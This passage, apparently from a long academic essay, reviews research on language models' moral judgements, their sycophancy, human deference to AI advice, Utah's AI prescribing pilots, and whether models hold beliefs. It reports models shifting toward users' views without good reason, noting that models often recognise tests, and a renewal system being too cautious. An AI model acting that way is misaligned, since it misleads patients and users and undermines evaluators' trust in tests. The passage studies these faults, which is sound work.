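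In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model judged the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. People chose against the majority in 17.31% of their answers, while the published figures for models ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models usually agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

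A second experiment compared eight kinds of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The models and 289 people agreed on the top two and the bottom two, but differed over how to trade one feature against another. People usually put age first, but they might pass over a young patient who drank frequently and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the less frequent drinker. Such a ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. It is perfectly consistent and would pass the strict version of a ranking test, but it never allows lower-ranked considerations, however strong, to outweigh a higher-ranked one.

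The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the cases, but the models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the rest. Rewording the option, such as to "I need more information", made little difference overall. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) also reports that models are often overconfident in moral dilemmas where people are torn.

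Training improved the models' predictions of people's choices more than their predictions of when people would hesitate and flip a coin. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of these, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of people's new choices before training and 77% after. A simple decision tree, a program with no knowledge of ethics, predicted 78%. After training, the models did flip coins, but over 60% of their flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where people had flipped.

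The people may not have been wiser. Hosseini told Fetzer (*Who gets the kidney?*, 2026) that people may express indecision because they "don't want to accept agency". A coin flip can settle a tie fairly, but it can also be a way to avoid blame.

These results are mostly compatible with Libert and colleagues' decisiveness condition once doubt is distinguished from randomness. The two can appear to conflict because Dickerson and colleagues criticise models for giving the same answer nearly every time, while Libert and colleagues mark models down for varying. But a model that gives the kidney to one patient in 60 of 100 conversations and to the other in the remaining 40 varies its answer without expressing doubt in any conversation. If it instead said every time that the case was too close to call, it would express doubt consistently, and Libert and colleagues would count its steady refusal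 to choose as decisive.

### Telling a model which morality to apply

If a model's values differ from its users', the users can try telling it which values to apply. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested this in *Human Realignment* because judges have to apply the law's values instead of their own, and software that judges use should do the same. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice some people to save more. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

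Each model answered under four conditions: with no moral guidance, with an instruction that human dignity forbids weighing lives against each other, with an instruction to balance dignity against the number of lives saved, and with an instruction to save as many lives as possible. The experiment produced 65,575 answers. Without guidance, the models chose the sacrifice 64% of the time, compared with 52% for people. The next table shows how often two of the models chose it under each instruction.

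| Model | No guidance | Dignity is absolute | Balance the two | Save the most lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 13% | 73% | 82% |

GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction about dignity. o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, followed it, but its answers changed little under the instruction to balance. GPT-3.5 refused to decide in 69% of cases under the dignity instruction and 80% under the balancing one.

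In the 2026 journal version, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Engel and colleagues repeated the experiment with four models from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answers closest to people's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured saving the greater number and did not respond much to instructions.

o3-mini's 73% is weak evidence of disobedience. An instruction to balance two considerations doesn't say how much each should weigh, and a model could balance them honestly and still save the five most of the time. GPT-4's results are odder. Asked whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, it always pushed him when told to balance, but only 80% of the time when told to save as many lives as possible. It also chose almost every time to cut up a healthy patient for her organs. There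 the wording may share the blame, because the researchers had added lines to some dilemmas to make them resemble trolley cases, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients."

Not all models favour the greater number in every scenario. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2025) found that two models switched between counting lives and following rules, depending on the scenario. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that answers from most of the 15 models tested strongly supported concern for everyone's welfare but rejected harming some people to help others.

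### Whether disagreeing with the public is a moral failing

Engel and colleagues compare GPT to "an elitist ruler" that imposes its values on the people. Some of their human answers came from a website of deliberately absurd trolley problems, whose visitors don't represent the public well. Even a better survey wouldn't make the majority a moral authority. Majorities have approved of slavery, and an adviser who disagreed with them was not at fault. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) also notes that, in studies of kidney allocation, individuals' answers are both diverse and unstable.

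The law also departs from popular opinion. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people in a building, ruling that the state may not weigh lives against each other. Engel and colleagues accept that the law need not follow opinion, but they argue that legislatures and courts should decide when it doesn't, rather than the designers of a language model. Their objection is about who has the authority to decide, so it would hold even if the model's values were better than the public's.

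A tester learns more from a model's disagreement with people when people are nearly unanimous. Dickerson and colleagues included cases in which one patient was better placed on every feature, and over 90% of people typically chose that patient. The models almost always agreed, and a model that didn't would need to justify its choice. In a contested case, a tester learns more from the model's reasons than from its verdict, though it is uncertain, as usual, whether those reasons produced the verdict.

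### Weighing several moral theories

Yaacov proposes an AI system that takes moral disagreement into account. His *normative moral pluralism* holds that several conflicting moral positions, but not all, can be acceptable in the same case. The system would list the people affected and what is at stake for them, gather arguments from different moral theories, discard any that fall below a "moral threshold", and weigh the rest without letting any one win automatically. Communities could adjust the weights, so a country might value achievement over equality, but no community could make the system accept discrimination against a religious minority.

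Yaacov's example is a care robot whose patient, Mr Johnson, has severe cognitive impairment and is violently resisting essential treatment. Concern for consequences favours sedating him at once. Respect for his autonomy counts against force, and virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do, favours keeping his trust. A system that picked one theory would sedate him heavily or leave him in danger. Yaacov's robot would use minimal sedation, guide him gently and reassure him.

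This example is an easy case for the theory because a compromise exists. A single kidney can't be shared, so the result there depends on the weights, and there is no agreed way to decide how many lives a broken promise is worth. The program that Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* does produce numbers, giving each case shares for consequences, duty and character that add up to 1. It identified the theory involved with 88.89% accuracy on a collection of 450 labelled cases. But even when a dilemma is mostly about duty, the shares don't show what duty requires or whether it should prevail.

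The threshold is contentious too. Yaacov would exclude a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though a major moral theory supports the refusal. German constitutional law, as Engel and colleagues describe it, bars the state from balancing lives, however large the numbers. Yaacov's threshold would therefore rule out a principle that a respected court enforces. He proposes a design but has not tested a working system. His proposal is most convincing as a list of what an adviser should be able to do, such as identify a neglected consideration and revise its account of what the case involves.

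Pluralists also have reason to be wary of ranking tests. Many of them think that some values can't be compared. If they are right, a good judge may have gaps in her moral preferences, like the woman choosing between two jobs. A test that forces a choice would record her arbitrary picks as judgements, and those picks might form a cycle. This could excuse some of the failures that Wasson and colleagues found, but not a verdict that changes with the order of two sentences.

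### A ranking that is consistent and wrong

A model that always treated disloyalty to an employer as worse than physical harm to a patient, with 99% confidence and in any wording, could pass every test that Wasson and colleagues set. It could also do well on Libert and colleagues' conditions, provided it chose what everyone affected, including the employer, wanted whenever they all agreed. Passing would show that the model's verdicts are structured enough to count as a ranking, which Wasson and colleagues regard as necessary but not sufficient for moral competence. It would not show that the model had weighed anything, because a fixed rule about the word "employer" could produce the same answers.

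A Humean would say that such a model is coherent but has terrible values, while a Kantian would say that it reasons badly. Either way, the heart patient should avoid its advice, and the only tests that would reveal the danger are those that assess the content of its judgements.

A bad ranking is more dangerous in one way when the model applies it consistently, because the model will harm every patient in the same position instead of some of them. Consistency also makes the fault easier to find, because a few well-chosen questions will reveal it. Whether the hospital can then correct the fault with an instruction depends on the model, since o3-mini followed the instruction about dignity and GPT-4 largely did not.

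## The view that rationality depends on social practice

A hospital can protect patients from an AI assistant's bad advice without changing the model, by having a surgeon read the advice first. Suppose the assistant is wrong about 10% of patients, and the surgeon, who works through each case before looking at the advice, catches 80% of the mistakes. Bad advice then reaches 2% of patients. Now suppose the hospital buys a new model that is wrong about only 5% of patients, but its advice is so persuasive that the surgeon stops working through the cases and catches only 20% of the mistakes. Bad advice then reaches 4% of patients. The new model would score higher in a test of the models alone, although patients were safer with the old one.

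Cases like this lead some philosophers and computer scientists to evaluate a model together with its users and the institutions around it. Some philosophers go further and hold that rationality itself is social, because being rational means exchanging reasons with others. An objection is that a castaway who works out the tides by herself seems rational. A defender can answer that she learned to reason from other people and now has to criticize her own reasoning. The hospital doesn't need to settle that argument, since the surgeon's case already gives it a reason to evaluate the model's users and institutional setting too.

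### What a speaker must be ready to defend

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed the best-known social account in the 1980s. His *communicative rationality* concerns how people handle claims more than which claims they make. On his account, anyone who sincerely tries to reach an understanding with someone else claims that what they say is true, that it is right by norms the other person could accept, and that they mean it. They also implicitly offer to back up each claim if challenged. A speaker who puts a claim beyond challenge can be accused of irrationality. Habermas contrasted this kind of speech with strategic speech, which aims only at getting a result. The assistant that mentioned the risk of harm only when patients asked was speaking strategically.

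A surgeon who tells a heart patient to have an operation claims that her advice is true, right and sincere, and each claim needs a different defence. She can support its truth with clinical trials. To show that it is right, she has to appeal to the patient's wishes and a doctor's duties. Sincerity is harder to argue for, and people mostly judge it by conduct. If she recommends the operation to patients but advises her own mother against it in the same circumstances, her conduct shows that her advice to patients is insincere.

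A chatbot does best on truth, because it can point to trials that other people can check. It can also give reasons why its advice is right, but it can't lose a medical licence or pay damages, so the hospital has to answer for that claim. Sincerity is the most doubtful of the three, since it seems to require a belief that matches the words. Bell (2026) makes a related point about testimony in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Most philosophers think testifying requires an intention to communicate, and Bell presumes that current AI systems have no such mental states.

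Bell would nonetheless treat chatbots *as if* they were human witnesses when that helps to answer a practical question, such as when a patient should defer to one. This works only where chatbots resemble human witnesses, and they differ most in sincerity. Here too the hospital can act in the chatbot's place, by publishing the chatbot's instructions and promising that none favours surgery. A tester could then compare what the chatbot tells patients with what it tells the hospital's managers.

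Critics argue that Habermas asks too much of people, who rarely have equal schooling, time or power. A frightened patient does not argue with a cardiologist on equal terms. Agreement also doesn't make a claim true, since doctors agreed for centuries that bloodletting worked. Habermas could reply that he was describing the conditions under which agreement would deserve respect, and that people seldom meet them. That reply is fair, but it means nobody can observe the ideal directly. A tester can only look for departures from it, such as a patient who had a good objection and no way to raise it.

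### From the machine to the people around it

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, applied a social view to AI before chatbots were in wide use. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she objects that Russell and Norvig's four programmes all treat an AI system as a lone individual that thinks or acts. She would add a third result, *change*, in which the system alters its surroundings and people then behave differently. For instance, an assistant that recommends surgery mainly for healthier patients makes surgery look safer in the hospital's records, and the next assistant may learn from those records to recommend it too freely.

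Dignum draws on feminist ethics and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity rests on ties to others. She takes from Ubuntu-inspired medical ethics the suggestion that breaking an ethical principle can be justified when it is likely to strengthen communal relationships. In the heart patient's case, one doctor might cite this as a reason to hide the 20% risk and keep the family calm, while another could answer that hiding it would damage trust once the family found out.

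Dignum objects to rational AI because nobody can optimise utility when the utility function is not completely known. This is a real difficulty, since the heart patient may well have gaps in her preferences. Dignum's claim that rational methods suit cases where all the information is available is weaker, because expected utility theory exists largely to handle the usual case, where some information is missing. Her point about change is stronger. A designer could in principle include people's reactions among the environments in Russell and Subramanian's formula, but an ordinary benchmark leaves them out.

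### Reliable answers and reasons that people can inspect

A patient who can't read a clinical trial may still be justified in trusting her surgeon. *Reliabilism*, a theory championed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, explains this by holding that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. *Internalists* reply that the believer must have access to reasons for the belief.

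Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a society needs both. Commuters who know no engineering can sensibly cross a bridge because engineers understand the standards behind it and can revise them when they find a reason to. Hila calls this *collective justification* and gives it three conditions. First, someone in each field must understand the reasons. Second, reliable channels must carry the results to everyone else. Third, because both of these sometimes fail, people have duties to reason carefully about their own work and to keep checking the sources they rely on for the rest.

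Hila worries that language models make the second condition easy to meet and tempt people to neglect the first. The surgeon still knows the reasons for the advice when only the patient defers, but if the surgeon defers to the assistant as well, nobody at the hospital can explain it. The advice may remain reliable for years, but nobody is likely to notice when a trial behind it turns out to be flawed.

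Hila also holds that language models only pass on what people have already justified. That view was common in 2024 but is hard to maintain now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, because nobody had a solution for it to pass on. The distinction between reliable output and inspectable reasons still holds, because mathematicians can check the proof themselves.

There is some evidence that people reason better when they have to show each other their reasons. Hila cites work by Moshman and Geil, who found that groups far outperformed individuals on the *selection task*. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would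 break the rule. Many people choose E and 4. In a group, someone can point out that the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back, and the others can see that this is correct.

### Changing an answer for a reason or to please

A patient can challenge a chatbot too, but the chatbot may back down because it tends to agree with its user rather than because the challenge is sound. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. It comes partly from post-training, because people sometimes prefer a well-written response that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't.

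Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, want assistants to do three things when people disagree: state the limits of their own view, state conflicts openly, and change position only for a reason. They call the last one *repair*. If the heart patient mentions a new scan that shows a stiff valve, the assistant should lower its credence in success from 0.8 to 0.5. If she only insists for the third time that she will be fine, its credence should stay at 0.8. A tester needs both conversations, because an assistant that never changed its mind would pass the second.

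Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers should not check only whether a model's answers, taken together, cover a fair range of views. If an assistant encouraged every hopeful patient to have surgery and every fearful patient to refuse, its advice over a year would look balanced, but each patient would have heard only her own opinion.

They also ran a small test on questions about contested values, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both models shifted towards the user's view and scored poorly on giving principled reasons for the change. Newer models have replaced both, so the result is better evidence that this fault can occur than of how common it is now.

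The test also needs a judge to decide which changes were principled, and Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that any scoring guide will reflect somebody's point of view. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, make a similar point about measures of machine intelligence. For example, a definition in terms of "economically valuable work" implies that other work matters less. The difficulty is smaller when the dispute is about facts. Bayes' rule gives the right answer for the stiff valve, provided everyone accepts the figures, but no similar rule decides whether a patient's independence matters more than her safety.

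A hospital could turn these ideas into four checks. First, it could check whether patients can question the advice and get an answer they can follow up. Second, it could check whether the advice changes in response to new evidence but not repeated insistence. Third, it could check what happens when the assistant and the surgeon disagree, especially whether the patient is told. Fourth, it should be able to name the person or company responsible for any harm. The model's replies would settle at most the second check and part of the first. The others depend on how the hospital has set things up, which is why Vishwarupe and colleagues think nobody can certify a model as pluralistic by examining the model alone.

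### What people do with wrong answers

People can also stop doing their share of the reasoning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. All participants were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could decline to answer. Some also had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that this model almost always got wrong.

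In the first experiment, participants could ask the model the questions live. It failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so in the later experiments the researchers showed wrong answers it had given earlier. Participants saw these only on request until the fifth experiment, when they appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions on which people suspended judgement, for example by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank.

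| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third (812) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth (843) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth (853) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The people with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of them must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI advice raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

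Money helped a little. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payments with every question, they asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and the share of right answers among those with access to AI rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI advice would weaken this effect. The results did not support the second prediction, because money did little to restore suspended judgement and its effect was about the same with AI as without.

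A correct answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so people should again have answered only when they had a better than 50% chance of being right. In the paid groups without AI, roughly 42–46% of the answers people gave were correct, so even they guessed slightly too often. In the paid groups with AI, only 15–17% were correct. In the fourth experiment, this works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions for people with AI, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

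Whether the participants were irrational is less clear. Marcoccia and colleagues say that deferring to the model can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has usually found chatbots right about films has good reason to believe one about a cartoon turtle, just as Lois had no reason to suspect her fish. So the experiments are stronger evidence that the people and the model did badly together than that the people reasoned badly. Still, people did better once money was at stake, although the advice was no better, so some of the earlier trust was probably careless.

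The choice of questions also limits what the experiments show about everyday use. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right on all but the hardest one. If the advice in the experiments had been right 80% of the time, participants would have made money by following it and lost money by declining, and the same behaviour would have looked like good judgement. Nobody has yet tested whether people suspend judgement as rarely when AI advice is usually correct. A model with a low guessing rate might also have prevented much of the harm by declining to answer.

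### Utah's prescribing pilots

A laboratory quiz can't show how doctors, patients and a company will behave around a medical system over many months. A test of the model alone can't show this either, because the tester's tidy cases leave out bad photographs, forgotten allergies and people who lie to get a drug. Models also often identify their situation as a possible test, which makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence of their behaviour in use.

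Utah is trying to close this gap by letting AI systems prescribe to real patients and relaxing the supervision in stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne creams and similar topical treatments to adults without an office visit. It chooses from pre-approved treatments using photographs of the face and answers to set questions, and it does not treat severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

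The number of patients at each stage limits which faults can be detected. A fault that harms one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but it will almost certainly appear among 500. A fault that harms one in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing even among 500, and by the third stage physicians will review only some of the cases. This plan may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be reckless for heart surgery.

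Utah also wrote some of the social criteria into a contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from advertising a product to its users unless it labels the advertisement and discloses any business tie to the seller. This places the claim to sincerity on the company, which can answer for it. The contract is not a state endorsement and can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is an open question whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

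In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has had permission since January 2026 to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for common drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar plan, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It advised against renewal in the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of those recommendations and thought the rest were too cautious.

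The first physician agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases. In about 6%, the system would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted more information first, and in about 9% it was too cautious. It is better for a medical system to err on the side of caution, because a needless referral usually does less harm than a dangerous renewal.

But these figures measure agreement, which can be high either because the system is good or because its reviewers defer to it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If they saw the system's recommendation before deciding, they were in much the same position as the people in the film quiz, although they knew far more about the subject. Doctronic could measure this effect by having some physicians decide without seeing the recommendation. The state has started an independent review.

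About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside team had found possible weaknesses against users who deliberately try to trick the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

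The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each of these agreements a controlled test of safety and governance practices. In April, however, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the renewal pilot only after the state signed the agreement, and it called for an immediate suspension. By a social standard, the late notice counts against the system however good its prescriptions are, because the people best placed to object couldn't do so beforehand. The state didn't suspend the pilot, but it replied to the board and later set up a joint working group with it.

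### Who is at fault when the whole system fails

Dignum writes that responsibility belongs to the people and organisations around an AI system, and that the artefact itself doesn't need to be ethical or trustworthy. Critics can reply that this excuses defective models. A hospital with a superb surgeon could use a worthless AI assistant for years without harming anyone, and the two would pass a standard applied only to their combined performance. The same standard can be unfair to a good model. If the assistant correctly reports an 80% chance of success and the patient takes this to mean she is certain to recover, the mistake is hers, but a joint score for the assistant and patient would count it against both.

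The first half of this reply conflates responsibility with fault. Even when a carmaker is responsible for a crash that its brakes caused, a mechanic can find that the brakes were defective. Likewise, we can hold a hospital responsible for its assistant and still test the assistant alone and reject it. Testers can address the second half by varying one part of the system at a time, giving the same model to different users and different models to the same users. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people with and without AI advice, but all the advice came from one model, so their results can't show whether the effect came from having a chatbot at all or from having a bad one.

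Even thorough comparisons won't divide the blame between the model and the surgeon. With the hospital's old model, bad advice reached 2% of patients. Halving either the model's error rate or the share of its mistakes that the surgeon missed would have reduced this to 1%, and cutting either to zero would have removed the harm completely. The hospital can use these calculations to see what would help, but not to work out how much of the 2% to attribute to each.

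Who is to blame depends on what each party had a duty to do and could have foreseen. A developer who knows that people readily adopt fluent wrong answers can be expected to plan for it, for instance by having the assistant state its confidence. Blaming the developer would be harsher if a patient had forged her medical records. Utah's contract with Nolla deals with part of the problem in advance by barring the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the system's outputs. An injured patient therefore knows whom to pursue, even before it is clear whether the harm came from the model, a blurred photograph or an inattentive physician.

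## Whether norms of rationality apply to language models, and to what

The hospital's assistant can give bad advice. This can make it irrational, rather than just faulty like a broken appliance, only if norms of rationality apply to language models. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, even when they agree on which answers are bad.

Part of the disagreement arises because "rational" has more than one sense. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, separate a thin sense from a fuller one. In the thin sense, which Russell's bounded optimality uses, a system is rational if it does its job, whatever goes on inside it. A language model can clearly be rational or not by that measure. In the fuller sense, rationality depends on the internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and on whether behaviour came from them in the right way.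 Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models have such states, which a toaster lacks.

### What would make an internal state a belief

Hofweber and colleagues reject the argument that, since models reliably answer that Paris is the capital of France, they must know it and therefore believe it. Their reason is that people can learn from things that know nothing. Tracks in the snow, for example, carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs.

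They assume, for the sake of argument, that some states inside a model represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an experiment that supports this assumption. Researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. A separate program that read only the model's internal activity could then classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

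However, one can represent something without believing it. A man who imagines that he is head chef at a French restaurant represents something false, but he makes no mistake. If he believes it, his belief is faulty simply because it is false. Truth is the *standard of correctness* for belief, and Hofweber and colleagues think this standard does not apply to the representations of a purely pre-trained model. Pre-training adjusts the model's internal states to predict text, and if a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, it would serve that purpose perfectly. On their view, such a model has no beliefs and is arational.

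When developers reward truthful answers in post-training, they select internal states partly for their contribution to truth, so truth can become part of what those states are for. The states can then be beliefs, with truth as their standard, and contradictory beliefs can't all meet that standard. Connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera might have the same effect. So might pre-training on text that developers chose because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

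This last condition has an odd consequence. Suppose two developers train identical programs on the same library, one because the books are accurate and the other because they were cheap. The two models have the same settings and give the same answers, so a tester who had only the models could not tell them apart. Yet under this condition only the first could have beliefs. Philosophers who explain functions by their history accept results like this, since a heart's function also depends on what hearts evolved to do.

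The link between post-training and truth is also loose. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they believe to be true. Raters also sometimes reward agreement instead. Rewards based on answers that a program can check follow the truth more closely, but they cover subjects like mathematics better than a patient's prospects. Their case would be stronger if researchers found that training for truthfulness turned states that tracked popular opinion into states that tracked the facts, including on questions where most people are wrong.

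### Reading a credence from the next word

To ask whether a model's credences are coherent, a tester must first find them. A model's token probabilities concern words, not events in the world. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap with what they call the *Minimal Assent Connection*. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare the probability of agreeing with the probability of disagreeing:

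cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the credence in p, as(p) is the total probability of all replies that simply agree, and ds(p) is the total probability of all replies that simply disagree. Suppose the question is whether the operation will cure the heart patient. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54, "sure" 0.06 and "no" 0.15. The other 0.25 goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree, such as advice to see a doctor. The credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. A quicker version that counts only "yes" and "no" gives 0.54 / 0.69, or about 0.78.

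The definition allows these credences to be incoherent. If the same model, when asked whether the operation will fail, assigns 0.21 to agreement and 0.39 to disagreement, its credence in failure is 0.35. Its credence in success is 0.8, so the two sum to 1.15 instead of 1.

A believer who aims at truth has a reason to avoid incoherent credences even if nobody offers a bet. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower Brier score (the sum of the squared errors) whatever happens. For example, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 score slightly better either way, with 0.405 and 0.605. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model whose internal states aim at truth ought to have coherent credences, just as a person ought to.

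Their method of measuring credence works only if the model's replies reveal what it believes, so they exclude models that can lie. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks this excludes too many models. If a model has any goal besides reporting the truth, such as sparing someone's feelings, its token probabilities show what it is likely to say, which may differ from what it believes.

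Models that reason before answering pose another problem for the formula. Such a model might conclude every time that the chance of a cure is 80%, and then answer "yes" because a cure is more likely than not. The formula would give it a credence of 1, even though it had estimated the chance at 0.8. Testers would probably do better to ask these models for a number.

Hofweber and colleagues apply coherence norms only to beliefs held at one time. They think norms for updating beliefs do not yet apply, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. This view seems too cautious in the case of the hospital's assistant. If its states are beliefs, a new scan in its context seems to count as evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research in which even GPT-2, a model from 2019, learned from examples in its prompt roughly in line with Bayes' rule.

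It is also hard to tell whether a contradictory answer breaks a norm. Internet text is full of contradictions, so a model trained on it may contradict itself because it has learned that text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. In a companion experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text. Hofweber and colleagues take this mostly as a sign that rational norms have some effect, but a model that only imitated its text would presumably show the same pattern.

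### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's internal activity instead of in its likely replies. They see no reason a text predictor couldn't have beliefs. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that usefulness for prediction is not enough.

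The usual tool is a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and then labels the sentence true or false. This is a little like guessing from a brain scan whether someone believes what she is reading. A probe can easily pick up something other than belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what it finds belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

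The representation must be *accurate* on settled questions whose answers the model ought to know. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because true answers to such questions also tend to have many other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to look up. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to an earlier test of common facts, a probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%, so it had evidently been tracking something other than truth.

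*Coherence* requires the representation to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and to handle sentences containing "and" or "not" correctly. A tester can check this without knowing which sentences are true. But a representation that tracks what most Westerners believe might pass almost as well as one that tracks what is true.

*Uniformity* requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that a probe developed on geography can also read beliefs about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from one study, in which truth seemed to be represented differently in positive and negative sentences about cities. They expect researchers to find more uniformity with better tools.

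The remaining condition is *use*. A representation that plays no part in producing the model's answers is not a belief, however accurate it is. Researchers can test for use by altering the representation and checking whether the answers change. If they flip the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, and the model starts recommending a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the model was probably using that state.

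A representation that did well on all four conditions would be a strong reason to say that a model has beliefs. If a model that had only been pre-trained had such a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein could call it belief-like, but Hofweber and colleagues would still have to deny that it was a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's verdict seems more useful to a tester because it depends on what the representation does, not on why somebody chose the training text.

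### Goldstein's argument that word prediction cannot be ideally rational

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce answers guarantees incoherence. Suppose claims A and B can't both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about each and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are coherent if they reflect how likely the claims are. But if the system always picks the most probable word, it denies A, denies B and affirms that one of them is true.

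The argument assumes that token probabilities are *semantically coherent*, meaning that they reflect how likely the sentences are to be true, so that "yes" to A and "no" to not-A get the same probability. It also assumes that the model remains uncertain and does not assign all the probability to one answer. The problem arises when the system turns reasonable probabilities into words.

This first example isn't very damaging. A sensible person with the same credences who had to guess yes or no would also answer no, no and yes, and some philosophers think that ordinary assertions are often just best guesses. Goldstein accepts that many readers won't be troubled by it, so he moves on to probabilities and then to choices.

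Suppose the model is torn between three estimates, each of which is coherent by itself:

| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with weight 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Estimate with weight 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
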